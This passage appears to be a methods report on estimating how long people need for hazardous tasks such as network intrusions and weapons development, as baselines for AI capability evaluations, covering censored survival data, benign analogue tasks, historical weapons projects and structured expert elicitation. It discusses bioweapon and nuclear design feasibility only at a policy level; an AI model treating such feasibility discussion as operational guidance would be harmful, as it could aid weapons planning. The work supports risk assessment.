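Survival analysis treats a failed attempt as a lower bound on the time needed, and safe makers have long relied on the same idea. The *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), from the American standards body ULSE, sorts safes into classes such as TL-15 and TL-30. The number is the net working time, in minutes, for which the safe must resist an attack with tools, according to the retailer Safe & Vault Store. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* states that two testers have 30 minutes for a TL-30 rating.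 The testers succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches right through the door or front face, according to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*.

The standard thus specifies the timing rules, the target and the success criterion, much as an evaluator should for an intrusion. But a TL-30 rating means that testers failed to open the safe within 30 minutes, so it gives only a lower bound. The safe might have lasted 31 minutes or three hours. The clock also covers only work on the safe itself. Safe & Vault Store notes that this net working time is typically only a fraction of the time a professional would need to break in, so the rating is not an estimate of how long a burglary would take.

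RAND's human study of AI and intrusion also produced mostly lower bounds. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three attack chains to complete from end to end between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants could use AI chatbots. Nearly everyone failed to complete the harder chains within the eight-hour limit. Only the participants without AI can serve as baseliners for human task times.

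If fewer than half of a group finish within eight hours, the group's median time is above eight hours. This holds whatever the distribution of times, provided that those who failed really worked for the full eight hours. To say how far above, an evaluator has to assume a distribution and fit it to finished and unfinished attempts together:

L = ∏ f(tᵢ) × ∏ (1 − F(cⱼ))

Each person who finished contributes f(tᵢ), the probability density at their completion time, to the likelihood L, and each person who stopped after cⱼ hours without finishing contributes 1 − F(cⱼ), the probability of needing longer than that. The best-fitting distribution is the one that makes L largest.

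The answer depends heavily on the assumption when few people finish. Suppose 40 people try a challenge and 2 of them have finished by the end of eight hours. Each distribution below makes that proportion, 5%, exactly what one would expect:

| Assumed distribution of times | Median time |
|---|---|
| Log-normal, σ = 0.7 | 25 hours |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 41 hours |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.5 | 94 hours |
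| Exponential | 108 hours |

An evaluator can't determine from two successes which row is right. If some of the 38 would never have succeeded, every row gives too short a time, and if more than half would never have succeeded, there is no median. The measured result is "more than eight hours", and any more specific figure is an estimate.

The formula also assumes that people stop for reasons unrelated to their progress. This is reasonable for someone who runs out of time, but not for someone who gives up after three hours because they are stuck. The formula treats that person as just as likely to finish soon as anyone else still working at three hours, so it underestimates the task time. Organisers can reduce the problem by paying people to stay until the limit and by recording why each person stopped.

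Leaving out failures also distorts comparisons. Aguirre and colleagues found that, among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. The share of novices who finished the easiest chain was 18 percentage points higher with AI. Some of those extra finishers were probably slow novices who would have failed without it, and their times would raise the AI group's average. If so, AI saved novices more time than the factor of 2.2 suggests.

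Evaluators can learn more from an unfinished attempt by timing each stage. RAND's chains were series of questions, and Stanford CRFM also divides its challenges into smaller steps for testing AI models. If most people complete the first four stages of a task and nobody completes the fifth, an expert needs to estimate only the fifth. But people who reach a late stage are faster than average, so their times on it will underestimate how long the whole group would take.

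A lower bound also applies only to people like those who attempted the task. In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, which solved each in under an hour. This does not show that the agent's time horizon exceeds eight hours, because time horizons usually refer to professionals, and RAND's participants were novices and technically trained people, some with a little security experience. A professional penetration tester might have finished the hardest chain in an afternoon.

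## Using benign tasks as analogues for weapons work

Because nobody can give a baseliner permission to develop a weapon, as a network's owner can for an attack on the network, evaluators can instead time people on an analogue task, which is harmless but requires similar work. They then ask experts how many times longer the hazardous task would take, and multiply the measured time by that ratio.

### Choosing the analogues

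The procedure has five steps:

1. List the kinds of work the hazardous task demands and the rough share of the time each would take.
2. Choose harmless tasks that demand the same kinds of work in similar shares.
3. Specify the person, tools, clock and success criterion, and time people on the harmless tasks.
4. Ask experts for the ratio of the hazardous task's time to each analogue's time, with a range, using the same structured questioning as for any other expert estimate.
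5. Make sure that at least one analogue is easier than the hazardous task and at least one is harder.

For laboratory work, the first two steps might produce a list like this:

| Kind of work | Harmless task that demands it |
|---|---|
| Finding and judging published information | Planning an experiment in an unfamiliar but harmless field |
| Learning a manual technique without a teacher | Practising a standard technique from videos until the results are consistent |
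| Keeping a process going for days | Growing baker's yeast through several rounds |
| Finding out why something failed | Diagnosing a fault that the organisers planted in an experiment |
| Making equipment work together | Assembling and calibrating a teaching set-up from bought parts |

A benign task needs more than a shared subject to be a good analogue for weapons work. Reading about a microbe and growing it are both microbiology, but someone who does the first quickly may be very bad at the second.

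A second analogue lets evaluators check the experts' ratios against each other. Suppose an easier analogue takes 30 hours and experts think the target would take twice as long, which gives 60 hours. A harder analogue takes 100 hours and they think the target would take 0.7 times as long, which gives 70 hours. These estimates roughly agree. If the experts had said 0.3, the second estimate would be 30 hours, and the evaluators would have to find out which comparison was wrong. The estimates could also agree and still be wrong, because a difficulty the experts overlooked would distort both ratios. The harder analogue is also expensive to time, and if most people fail it, it gives only a lower bound.

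### Why a ratio may be easier to judge

An expert's habitual errors can cancel out in the ratio of two time estimates. Suppose the target truly takes time T, the analogue truly takes time A, and the expert always guesses a fraction b of the true time. The two guesses are then bT and bA, and their ratio is T/A whatever b is. For example, an expert who guesses half the true time for every task would still get the ratio exactly right. Disagreements about what counts as finishing cancel in the same way, as long as each expert uses the same definition for both tasks.

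An expert's errors don't cancel if they differ between the tasks. If the expert guesses half the true time for the analogue and a quarter of it for the target, the estimated ratio of target time to analogue time will be half what it should be. This could easily happen in weapons work, because most experts have done something like the analogue and know the target only from reading.

Evaluators could test whether asking for ratios improves experts' time estimates by timing people on pairs of harmless tasks. One group of experts would estimate the second task's time without knowing the first's. Another group would learn the first task's measured time and then estimate the second in hours, and a third would learn the same time and estimate the ratio of the second task's time to the first's. Each expert's error is |ln(estimate ÷ measured time)|, which treats an estimate of half the measured time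 and one of double as equally wrong. If the ratio group beat the uninformed group but not the group that answered in hours, the benefit would come from knowing a reference time rather than from answering with a ratio.

The choice of pairs could determine the result. Two similar programming jobs would make ratios look more reliable than they are. A fairer test would compare the same technique on a familiar organism and on one the experts had never handled.

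### A worked example

Suppose evaluators put the median time for an analogue at 30 hours, with a 90% range of 18 to 50. The range describes their uncertainty about the median, and individual people vary much more. If σ is 1, as in earlier examples, they would need about ten successful baseliners to get a range this narrow, which means about 500 hours of work. Experts then judge the ratio to be 2, with a 90% range of 1 to 4. If both quantities are log-normal and their errors are independent, the calculation is:

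1. Multiply the medians: 30 × 2 = 60 hours.
2. Turn each range into a standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. A 90% range covers 3.29 standard deviations, so the analogue has ln(50/18)/3.29 = 0.311 and the ratio has ln(4/1)/3.29 = 0.421.
3. Combine them: √(0.311² + 0.421²) = 0.523.
4. Turn the result back into a range: exp(1.645 × 0.523) = 2.37, so the range runs from 60/2.37 to 60 × 2.37, or about 25 to 142 hours.

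Multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together would give 18 to 200 hours. That is too wide for a 90% range, because the analogue's time and the ratio are unlikely to be both very high or both very low. Under these assumptions, the 18-to-200-hour range would contain the true median about 98% of the time.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the ratio. Even if evaluators timed enough people to know the analogue's median exactly, the range would narrow only to 30 to 120 hours. Halving the standard deviation of the ratio would narrow it slightly more, to 32 to 111 hours. So after about ten baseliners, evaluators may gain more by finding a closer analogue than by timing more people on the old one.

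Errors in the analogue's time and in the ratio may not be independent. If the people timed on the analogue were unusually skilled, the analogue's time will be too short, and experts who watched them may also set the ratio too low. A correlation of 0.5 would widen the range to about 21 to 171 hours.

All these ranges are for the median person. For one person picked at random, with σ still 1, the 90% range would be about 9 to 384 hours.

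### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a credible nuclear weapon from published sources. This was a permitted version of part of a weapons project, and the government kept the results secret. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that the laboratory expected the work to take one year. A third physicist joined in March 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The remaining two finished their draft report that December, about two and a half years after the project began.

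The recorded effort was "three man years", or about 6,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. Fulton's State Department memo, *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, describes the same project as three physicists working part-time for about three years. Multiplying three people by three years while overlooking "part-time" would give nine person-years, three times the recorded effort.

The experiment reproduced one difficulty of a secret project well, which was not knowing whether the design would work. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that they could not pick up hints from its members' reactions. They learned whether their design would have worked only after their final briefing.

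Three person-years has several weaknesses as an estimate of task time. It comes from one team, so it doesn't show how much teams vary. It covers only design, not obtaining materials or building anything. The physicists were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. This suggests that a typical team would need longer for a whole project.

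But the physicists also made the job harder than it had to be. They had been told to produce a credible weapon, which left the choice of design to them. They acknowledged that they could have finished a different design much sooner, and they chose theirs partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two critics of the experiment pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

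### Project BACCHUS

Project BACCHUS (also spelled BACUS or BACHUS) was an American attempt to imitate a secret biological weapons plant using harmless substitutes. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), a spokeswoman said the team used commercial equipment and produced only simulants. The aim was to find out whether such a plant would give off detectable signs. An official summary by International Information Programs (2001) describes the aim as learning how easily someone could buy the materials, and neither aim required timing the work.

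The public dates are hard to reconcile. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) dates the project to 1998–2000, with test runs in November 1999 and August 2000, and gives its cost as $1.6 million. GlobalSecurity.org's *Nevada Test Site* puts the start in 1997 and the cost at roughly $1 million. *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax* (Lowy, 2001) reports that the team began building the laboratory in late 1999 and had its first output within weeks.

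All three could be right if the earlier dates refer to planning and approval. The time to the first output could then be a few weeks or more than two years, depending on which date is taken as the start. No one can convert either figure into working hours, because the agency's spokeswoman would not tell AlterNet how many people had worked there.

The short figure also reflects favourable conditions. Lowy reports that the staff were microbiologists and engineers with experience common in industry, though none was a weapons specialist. They had government funding and a secure site. They stopped before the later stages of weapons work because, according to the agency's former head, officials did not want to violate the treaty. "Within weeks" therefore covers only the part of the job most like ordinary industrial work.

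### Novices in a real laboratory

The best recent data come from a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave them five benign tasks that together imitate a longer project with both peaceful and harmful uses. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with the developers' safety filters switched off.

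The organisers gave participants goals but no methods, so they had to find their own instructions and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

Only 5 of 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%) and 4 of 77 with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks. The median time for such novices is therefore more than the trial's eight weeks, assuming most of them would eventually have finished. The trial provides no working time per task, even for those who succeeded, because people worked on several tasks in parallel. Hong and colleagues instead treat the dates of success as a measure of overall efficiency. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, but the groups' times on the other tasks did not differ significantly.

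Before the results were known, experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Missing a success rate by a given amount can imply very different errors in time, depending on the assumed distribution:

| Group | Forecast | Result | Median time ÷ forecast median, log-normal with σ = 1 | Same, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
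| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 5.9 |

Chance could explain the first miss, since 5 successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, but it can't plausibly explain the second. The forecasters seem to have judged the unaided novices fairly well but badly overestimated how much AI would help. People did much better at growing cells than the organisers had expected, so the errors weren't all in the same direction.

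The type of analogue matters a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat those without it on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology problems. An evaluator who used such problems as analogues for laboratory work would have expected a large benefit from AI, as the forecasters did. The results may still be a good guide to the desk work in a weapons project.

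The trial omits many of the difficulties of a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy anything, and worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified, without having to combine the results. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and the 25 of 153 who left early or missed too many sessions were counted as failures, so a determined group might do better. The AI models were from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about the help available in late 2026.

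### Tacit knowledge

Experts judging a ratio can easily miss tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that cells are healthy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists about it. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she describes a Soviet facility that recruited leading civilian scientists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. Americans who started without such trainers told her they had needed about two decades.

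If she is right, most analogues will give times that are too short, because people can do a harmless task with civilian skills. She also argues that experience with one disease organism helps little with another. If so, a ratio based on an expert's own organism could be too low for a different one. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, likewise concludes that militarily useful weapons require more than money, recipes and equipment.

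Written instructions would only partly close the gap. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that laboratories usually modify standard protocols and rarely record the changes, in a passage from her book reproduced in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016).

These spans of five and twenty years measure how long whole organisations took to master a field, not how long a task takes. The organisations were often pursuing weapons for large-scale military use, and the spans depend on the scientists' own judgement of when they knew enough. A small group with a more modest aim might need to learn much less. The novice trial is also a reason not to apply one large multiplier for tacit knowledge to every task. Its organisers had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the participants without AI managed it. Both groups rated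 YouTube as their most useful resource, so video may convey some skills that text cannot.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews also suggest a way to improve the experts' judgments. Former weapons scientists from both countries first told her that a terrorist group could easily make a biological weapon. When she asked them to go through the process stage by stage, they kept adding people and skills the group would need, and eventually agreed that it was not so simple. Experts judging a ratio could do the same exercise privately before answering, without writing down the stages.

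### Secrecy, safety and supplies

Secrecy usually makes work slower. People who must hide what they are doing can't ask a colleague why an experiment failed, and they may spend hours concealing purchases. The Arms Control Association's review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book notes that American weapons scientists could talk to colleagues in universities and industry, which helped tacit knowledge spread, while Soviet weapons scientists had much less freedom to do so. An analogue can already include part of this delay. The novice trial blocked email and messaging and did not let participants post questions online, so an expert who starts from its results should not add the full delay from isolation.

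Dangerous material requires protective equipment and slower handling, and people need to learn to work under those conditions. A reckless group could skip the precautions and finish a step sooner than a careful baseliner, but it would run a greater risk of an accident that ended the project. Evaluators should ask about that risk separately from the time.

Missing supplies nearly always lengthen a project, but much of the delay is waiting, which doesn't count as working time. The hours people spend searching, ordering and improvising don't grow in proportion to the technical work, so evaluators should add them separately instead of including them in the ratio. If the worked example's 60 hours covered only the technical step and finding supplies took another 40, the total would be 100 hours.

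When experts estimate a separate multiplier for each difference between the tasks, the combined multiplier grows quickly. Three differences that each make the work take 1.5 times as long would together make it take about 3.4 times as long. If two of them describe the same difficulty, such as isolation and the lack of a teacher, the right figure may be closer to 2.3. Organisers can guard against this double counting by also asking for the overall ratio and discussing any large discrepancy.

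### Not knowing whether it worked

Benign tasks usually have a quick test of success. In the novice trial, participants in one task could submit samples daily and get results within 24 hours. A weapons developer may have no safe or discreet way to check a product, and may discover a mistake only at the end or not at all.

Suppose a task has five stages of 10 hours each, and each stage goes wrong one time in five. If people discover a mistake as soon as they finish a stage, they repeat only that stage, and the expected total is 5 × 10/0.8, or about 63 hours. If they can test only the finished product, all five stages must go right in the same run. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the expected total rises to 50/0.8⁵, or about 153 hours. Late feedback alone makes the task about 2.4 times as long. Like the earlier calculation for failed attempts, this one assumes that people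 don't improve with practice.

Without a test, people may stop after 50 hours, wrongly believing that they have succeeded. They then stop sooner than people doing the analogue, but would take longer to succeed, if they ever did. Experts need to know whether they are estimating the time until people stop or the time until they succeed. Evaluators can also build this difficulty into the analogue by withholding results until the end, as Livermore did with its physicists.

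### Records of past attacks

Records of how long real attackers spent preparing are a possible alternative to analogues, but they are incomplete. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* takes its figures on physical attacks from a 2017 analysis by Smith, Gruenwald and Damphousse of American terrorism cases, in which only 272 of the 1,360 cases had usable times. The taxonomy paper gives a median of 95 days and lower and upper quartiles of 20 and 285 days. The middle half of these cases therefore took 20 to 285 days, although the paper gives that range as 20 to about 95.

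Like the paper's records of intrusions, these figures measure calendar time from the first known preparation to the attack. Investigators reconstruct them from evidence such as court records, financial transactions and witness testimony, which can date a purchase or a meeting but rarely show how many hours anyone worked. The figures also include days spent choosing a target or waiting for a particular date, which involve no technical work.

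The cases with usable times may also be unusual. Plots that left a long trail of evidence are easier to date, and a plot looks shorter than it was when nobody noticed the early preparations. The records also cover terrorism in general, and most terrorist attackers use guns or simple explosives and do no laboratory work.

Planning records are more useful for checking whether a group is likely to have enough time for an estimated amount of work. Three people who each spare 20 hours a week can work about 800 hours in 95 days. That would be ample for a 60-hour step but far too little for a project on the scale of the Nth Country Experiment, which would take them about two years.

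## Running a structured elicitation of task times

Timing an analogue still leaves someone to judge how much longer the hazardous task would take, and some steps have no usable analogue at all. An evaluator could simply ask one knowledgeable person, but would not find out how much another might have disagreed. Structured expert judgment is a fixed procedure for drawing quantitative estimates with uncertainty from several experts and combining them. A typical session has six steps:

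1. The organisers recruit experts with direct and varied experience of similar work.
2. Every expert receives the same task statement and can ask what it means.
3. Each expert privately gives a low, a middle and a high time, with reasons.
4. The experts see one another's times and reasons, and usually discuss them.
5. Each expert privately answers again.
6. The organisers combine the second answers into one time with a range.

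*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a structured elicitation procedure for conservation scientists. It allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation, with at most 20 to 30 questions.

### Choosing the experts

Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are very poor guides to who will estimate well. Their main requirement for participants is that they can understand the questions. They aim for 10 to 20 people, although the studies they cite found little improvement beyond 6 to 12, and they urge organisers to seek out people who add variety.

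For a laboratory task, a varied panel might include a technician who does similar work every week and a teacher who has watched beginners fail at it. Someone who knows the work only from reading can still contribute, but a panel made up entirely of such people would probably miss the same practical difficulties.

### The first round

Experts need to know which uncertainty they are expressing. Suppose the question is how many working hours will pass before 50 of the 100 people in the task statement have succeeded. Nobody knows the true figure, so each expert gives three:

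- **5th percentile:** a time with only a 5% chance that the true figure is shorter
- **50th percentile:** a time that the true figure is as likely to exceed as not
- **95th percentile:** a time with only a 5% chance that the true figure is longer

An expert who answers 6, 20 and 90 hours is 90% sure that the median person would need between 6 and 90 hours. Individual times would vary more than that.

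Many experts find percentiles difficult. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from Britain's defence laboratory, notes that people struggle to judge the extremes of a distribution because few comparable events come to mind. It recommends asking for the median and quartiles instead, then fitting a curve and showing the expert the 5th and 95th percentiles it implies. When Dstl tried the method on four analysts, asking them to estimate the road distance between two football stadiums, they struggled at first to understand what a quartile was.

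Hemming and colleagues ask each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies in that range. They cite an experiment in which people who chose their own confidence level were less overconfident. An analyst then converts every range to the same confidence level by scaling the distance from the best guess to each end by the same factor. For example, a range given with 50% confidence becomes 1.8 times as wide when converted to 90%.

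That conversion can fail for durations. Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 8 hours, a highest of 60 and a best guess of 20, and is 50% sure the range contains the true time. The stretched range runs from −1.6 to 92 hours. Hemming and colleagues cut off impossible values, but a lower limit of zero hours would not be much better. If the analyst instead assumes a log-normal shape on each side of the best guess, the range becomes roughly 2 to 290 hours. The expert may never have meant anything as long as 290 hours, so the analyst should show them the converted range and let them change it.

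The phrase "best guess" is also ambiguous, because Hemming and colleagues don't specify whether it means the mean, the median or the most likely value. Dstl's guide suggests that facilitators obtain the median by asking for the most likely value, but the most likely time is shorter than the median when times are log-normal. Organisers should instead ask for the time that the true figure is equally likely to fall above or below.

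### Questions about durations

Experts can more easily consider very different durations if the answer sheet has a logarithmic scale, with equal spaces between 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. This matters most in what Dstl calls the trial roulette method, in which an expert distributes 10 to 20 chips among ten equal intervals to show how likely the task time is to fall in each. If the intervals cover 0 to 1,000 hours, every time below 100 hours falls in the first interval. Ten intervals that double in width, from 1–2 hours to 512–1,024 hours, would let the expert distinguish a day's work from a week's.

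The order of the questions also matters. Hemming and colleagues ask for the lowest and highest values before the best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For durations, it seems sensible to ask for the highest value first. An expert who first imagines a smooth run may add only a little time for problems, while starting with the 95th percentile requires the expert to consider what could prolong the work. A useful prompt is "Suppose the task took ten times as long as you expected. What happened?"

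Any number that experts see beforehand can become an anchor, which pulls their answers towards it even if it is irrelevant. Hemming and colleagues therefore hold back background data until after the first round. Organisers should do the same with AI results and other people's estimates. The task statement may also contain an anchor. In the model statement for the yeast experiment, everyone stops at 40 hours, which an expert could take as a hint about how long the work should take. Organisers could hold that limit back until they ask how many people will not have finished.

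The measured time of an analogue is also an anchor, though a useful one. If organisers reveal it between rounds, it can't influence the experts' first answers, and the change in their second answers will give some idea of how strongly it affected them.

Organisers should ask for the time of the whole task as well as the times of its parts. The median for the whole need not equal the sum of the medians for the parts. In the earlier example of five steps with medians of 4 hours each, the median for the whole task is about 28 hours if the step times are independent. If the same people are slow at every step, it is closer to the sum of the medians, 20 hours. An expert who answers 4 hours for each step and 28 for the whole is therefore consistent. If the expert answers 80 for the whole, the organisers should ask what work the list of steps leaves out.

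### Discussion and the second round

Before anyone else sees the answers, an analyst should check them for entry errors. Hemming and colleagues often find numbers in the wrong box or in the wrong units. If the form asks for hours and an expert writes "3" to mean three eight-hour working days, the recorded time is one-eighth of what the expert meant.

The organisers then graph everyone's ranges, each labelled with a codename. A facilitator picks contrasting answers and asks what could make the true figure that high or that low. With task times, it helps to compare first how many stages each person assumed. Hemming and colleagues want experts to use the discussion to clear up misunderstandings, share evidence and test one another's reasoning, rather than to reach agreement. They keep unusual answers unless these are clearly impossible. An expert who says 300 hours when the others say about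 20 may have watched that kind of work fail repeatedly.

A guide to the method gives an example in which a panel estimated the density of a starfish species on an Australian reef. The average in the first round was 10.16, although all but one of the experts had answered 0.50 or less. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. One example from a guide doesn't show how often discussion helps.

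In the second round, the experts answer privately again. Hemming and colleagues leave out anyone who dropped out after the first round, and they publish the individual answers alongside the combined one to show how much the experts disagreed.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The session described so far mostly follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). Two well-known alternatives are Delphi, in which experts respond to one another's answers without meeting, and SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), in which they work together towards a single answer.

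| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Experts see a limited summary of the answers | One open discussion between two private rounds | Long discussion with a facilitator |
| Anonymity | Experts stay anonymous | Codenames hide who gave which estimate | Experts explain their own estimates to the group |
| Final number | Organisers combine the last answers with equal weight | Organisers combine the second answers, usually with equal weight | The group settles on one distribution |

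The Delphi column follows slides from Experts in Uncertainty, a research network on expert judgment, which also describe Delphi as seeking consensus. *SHELF* (Gosling, 2018) likewise describes consensus as the aim of a SHELF group. The experts need not give up their own views to reach it. O'Hagan, one of the framework's creators, explains in the lecture *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (2023) that the facilitator asks the group what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion.

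Dstl prefers SHELF because well-informed experts can teach the others and nobody has to choose a formula for averaging their answers. Dstl relies partly on advice from academics at Sheffield, where SHELF originated. It also warns that strong personalities can dominate, dissenters may hide their views, and groups can become overconfident. It recommends using only four to eight experts. Hemming and colleagues, who favour their own protocol, cite evidence that adding one discussion to a standard Delphi study makes the answers more accurate. In healthcare, where no prescriptive guidance exists, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols, including SHELF, IDEA and a modified Delphi, to help fill that gap.

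For task times, IDEA seems the best default. Experts answering the same question can easily picture different tasks, so discussion is valuable, and a private second round lets a technician disagree with a famous professor. SHELF may work better for five people who can meet in one secure room. According to the SHELF website, even an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent session by following its documentation carefully. Delphi is the natural choice if participants must not learn each other's identities.

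### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts give medians of 8, 20 and 60 hours. The arithmetic mean is (8 + 20 + 60)/3, or about 29 hours. The geometric mean is the cube root of 8 × 20 × 60, or about 21 hours. The difference grows if one expert gives an extreme answer:

| Experts' medians | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 20 and 60 hours | 29 hours | 21 hours | 20 hours |
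| 8, 20 and 600 hours | 209 hours | 46 hours | 20 hours |

The geometric mean is usually the best choice for durations, because one extreme answer affects it without dominating it. The median is more stable, but it would stay the same even if the third expert had good reason to say 600.

Combining the ranges is harder. Suppose each expert's 90% range runs from a third of their median to three times it, so the first expert's range is about 3 to 24 hours and the third's is 20 to 180. The organisers could take the geometric mean of the three low ends and of the three high ends, which gives 7 to 64 hours. But that range is proportionally no wider than each expert's own, so it doesn't reflect their disagreement. Alternatively, the organisers could have a computer draw many thousands of times, each from the distribution of an expert picked at random. If the distributions are log-normal, the median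 is still about 21 hours, but the 90% range widens to about 4 to 121 hours.

Hemming and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of each end of the experts' ranges because participants understand it easily. They acknowledge that in recent studies of data from 73 earlier elicitations, this performed poorly compared with combining whole distributions. When experts disagree as much as these three do, the wider range produced by combining distributions seems to reflect their uncertainty better. Both methods give every expert equal weight, though organisers who have tested the experts can give more weight to those who did well.

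### What hazardous subjects change

Few people are qualified to estimate how long weapons work takes, and many of them will decline. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a Delphi study of biosecurity, recruited from the German-speaking countries, asked participants to refer others and aimed for 8 to 20 people. Referrals fill a panel efficiently, but they tend to bring in colleagues who have read the same papers and learned from the same teachers.

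Dstl warns that averaging can count the same knowledge twice if the experts' expertise overlaps. The effect can be large. If the experts' errors are equally large and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth only this many independent ones:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors is ρ = 0.5, ten experts give about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise that number to 2. Organisers can look for shared sources of error by asking each person whether an estimate comes from their own practical work, from supervising others or from reading, and which sources they read. One expert with separate experience may add more information than several who rely on the same account.

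Some of the best-informed people learned about weapons work in classified programmes, so they may be unable to give reasons for their estimates. Even from an estimate without reasons, the other experts could learn that a step is harder than the public literature suggests. Organisers can run a separate panel for people with security clearances and compare only each panel's combined results. But a clearance does not guarantee practical knowledge. According to *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, a policy brief from International Security, intelligence analysts who assess biological threats have only limited and ad hoc relationships with science advisers.

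Hemming and colleagues encourage participants to consult anyone outside the panel, which would be reckless if the task statement were sensitive. Their use of codenames, encrypted files and a set date for deleting data is still useful, but an expert who explains in writing why a step takes so long may end up describing what goes wrong and how to avoid it. Instead of asking for written reasons, organisers can offer fixed categories, such as "repeated failure", "waiting" or "learning a manual skill", and keep any fuller discussion oral and unrecorded.

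The people running the elicitation should also divide the task so that no participant and no record contains all of it. Each part gets a code, different experts estimate different parts, and the list linking codes to parts is stored separately. The analyst who adds up the times needs to see only codes and hours.

Showing each expert only one part of the task is a safeguard, but it makes the estimate worse. If twelve experts share four parts equally, only three people estimate each part, and nobody can judge how long it would take to fit the parts together. The organisers could tell two or three thoroughly vetted people the goal of the whole task, but not the list of parts, and ask them to estimate the total time. The organisers could then compare this total with the sum of the estimates for the parts, although such a small group could easily be wrong.

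### Elicitations of biological and cyber risk

Researchers have often asked experts about hazardous subjects, but usually about risk rather than task times. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, found that experts disagreed widely about the danger from biological weapons. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* reports similar disagreement among a small group of experts who rated the risk posed by four research projects. For two of the projects, their ratings spanned four points of a five-point scale.

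Two people who disagree about risk may still agree that a step takes 200 hours, because they may disagree about whether anyone would attempt it or how much harm would follow. Asking how long a specified person would take to do a specified task removes those causes of disagreement, but experts may still differ about the work itself.

Later studies have used formats that would suit task times. For GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. The report combines their answers by taking the median at each percentile. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters predicted the annual risk of a human-caused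 epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

The closest example in AI evaluation comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and ran a Delphi study with human experts for one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. At that rate, recruiting ten experts would take nearly 50 invitations.

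The experts estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often they attacked, their chance of success and the damage they caused. They answered in IDEA's question format over two private rounds, with an online discussion in between. The model had ten such factors, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. Murray and colleagues say this takes weeks or months, and they skipped factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success. For the other scenarios they relied on AI-generated estimates.

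Experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. The variation for quantities also grew as the AI abilities became more advanced. Murray and colleagues point out that this could be because a probability can't exceed 1. Task times, like these quantities, have no upper limit, so organisers should expect estimates to vary widely, especially for the hardest tasks.

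Some experts were also much better than others at recognising when they might be wrong. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. An outlier with a narrow range may be right, but it is worth asking that person for more evidence. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the supplied baseline for attacks without AI, which may have been an oversight.

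### Attack times in security certification

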